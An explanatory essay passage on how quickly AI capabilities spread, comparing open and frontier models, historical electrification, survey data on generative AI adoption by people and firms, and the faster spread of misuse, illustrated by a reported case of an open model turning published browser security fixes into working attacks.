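A capability can be available long before many people use it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, despite the excitement at its release. That is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that companies now pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the open models that came closest to the frontier on tests in early 2025 were not yet good enough to matter much commercially.

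Even a useful technology can take decades to spread through an economy. The economic historian Paul David reported in 1990 that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many factories had been built around one large steam engine, and owners gained the most from electricity only after they redesigned the building and the flow of work.

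People have taken up AI much faster than that. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The personal computer and the internet both had slower starts. Firms were slower than individuals to adopt AI, with the share of US businesses using it to produce goods or services rising from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025, according to Census Bureau surveys. The gap is partly because the Census Bureau asks a narrower question, and use has very likely grown since.

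Employers also affect how quickly workers adopt a capability. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, in late 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them for work, compared with 47% elsewhere, although both groups had access to the same tools. Some of those employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff already liked them, but permission and training plausibly explain much of the gap.

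Slow adoption gives workers and firms some time to adjust, even when a model could in principle do their work. It gives much less protection against misuse, because one capable attacker is enough to do harm, while each possible victim has to improve its own defenses. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates.
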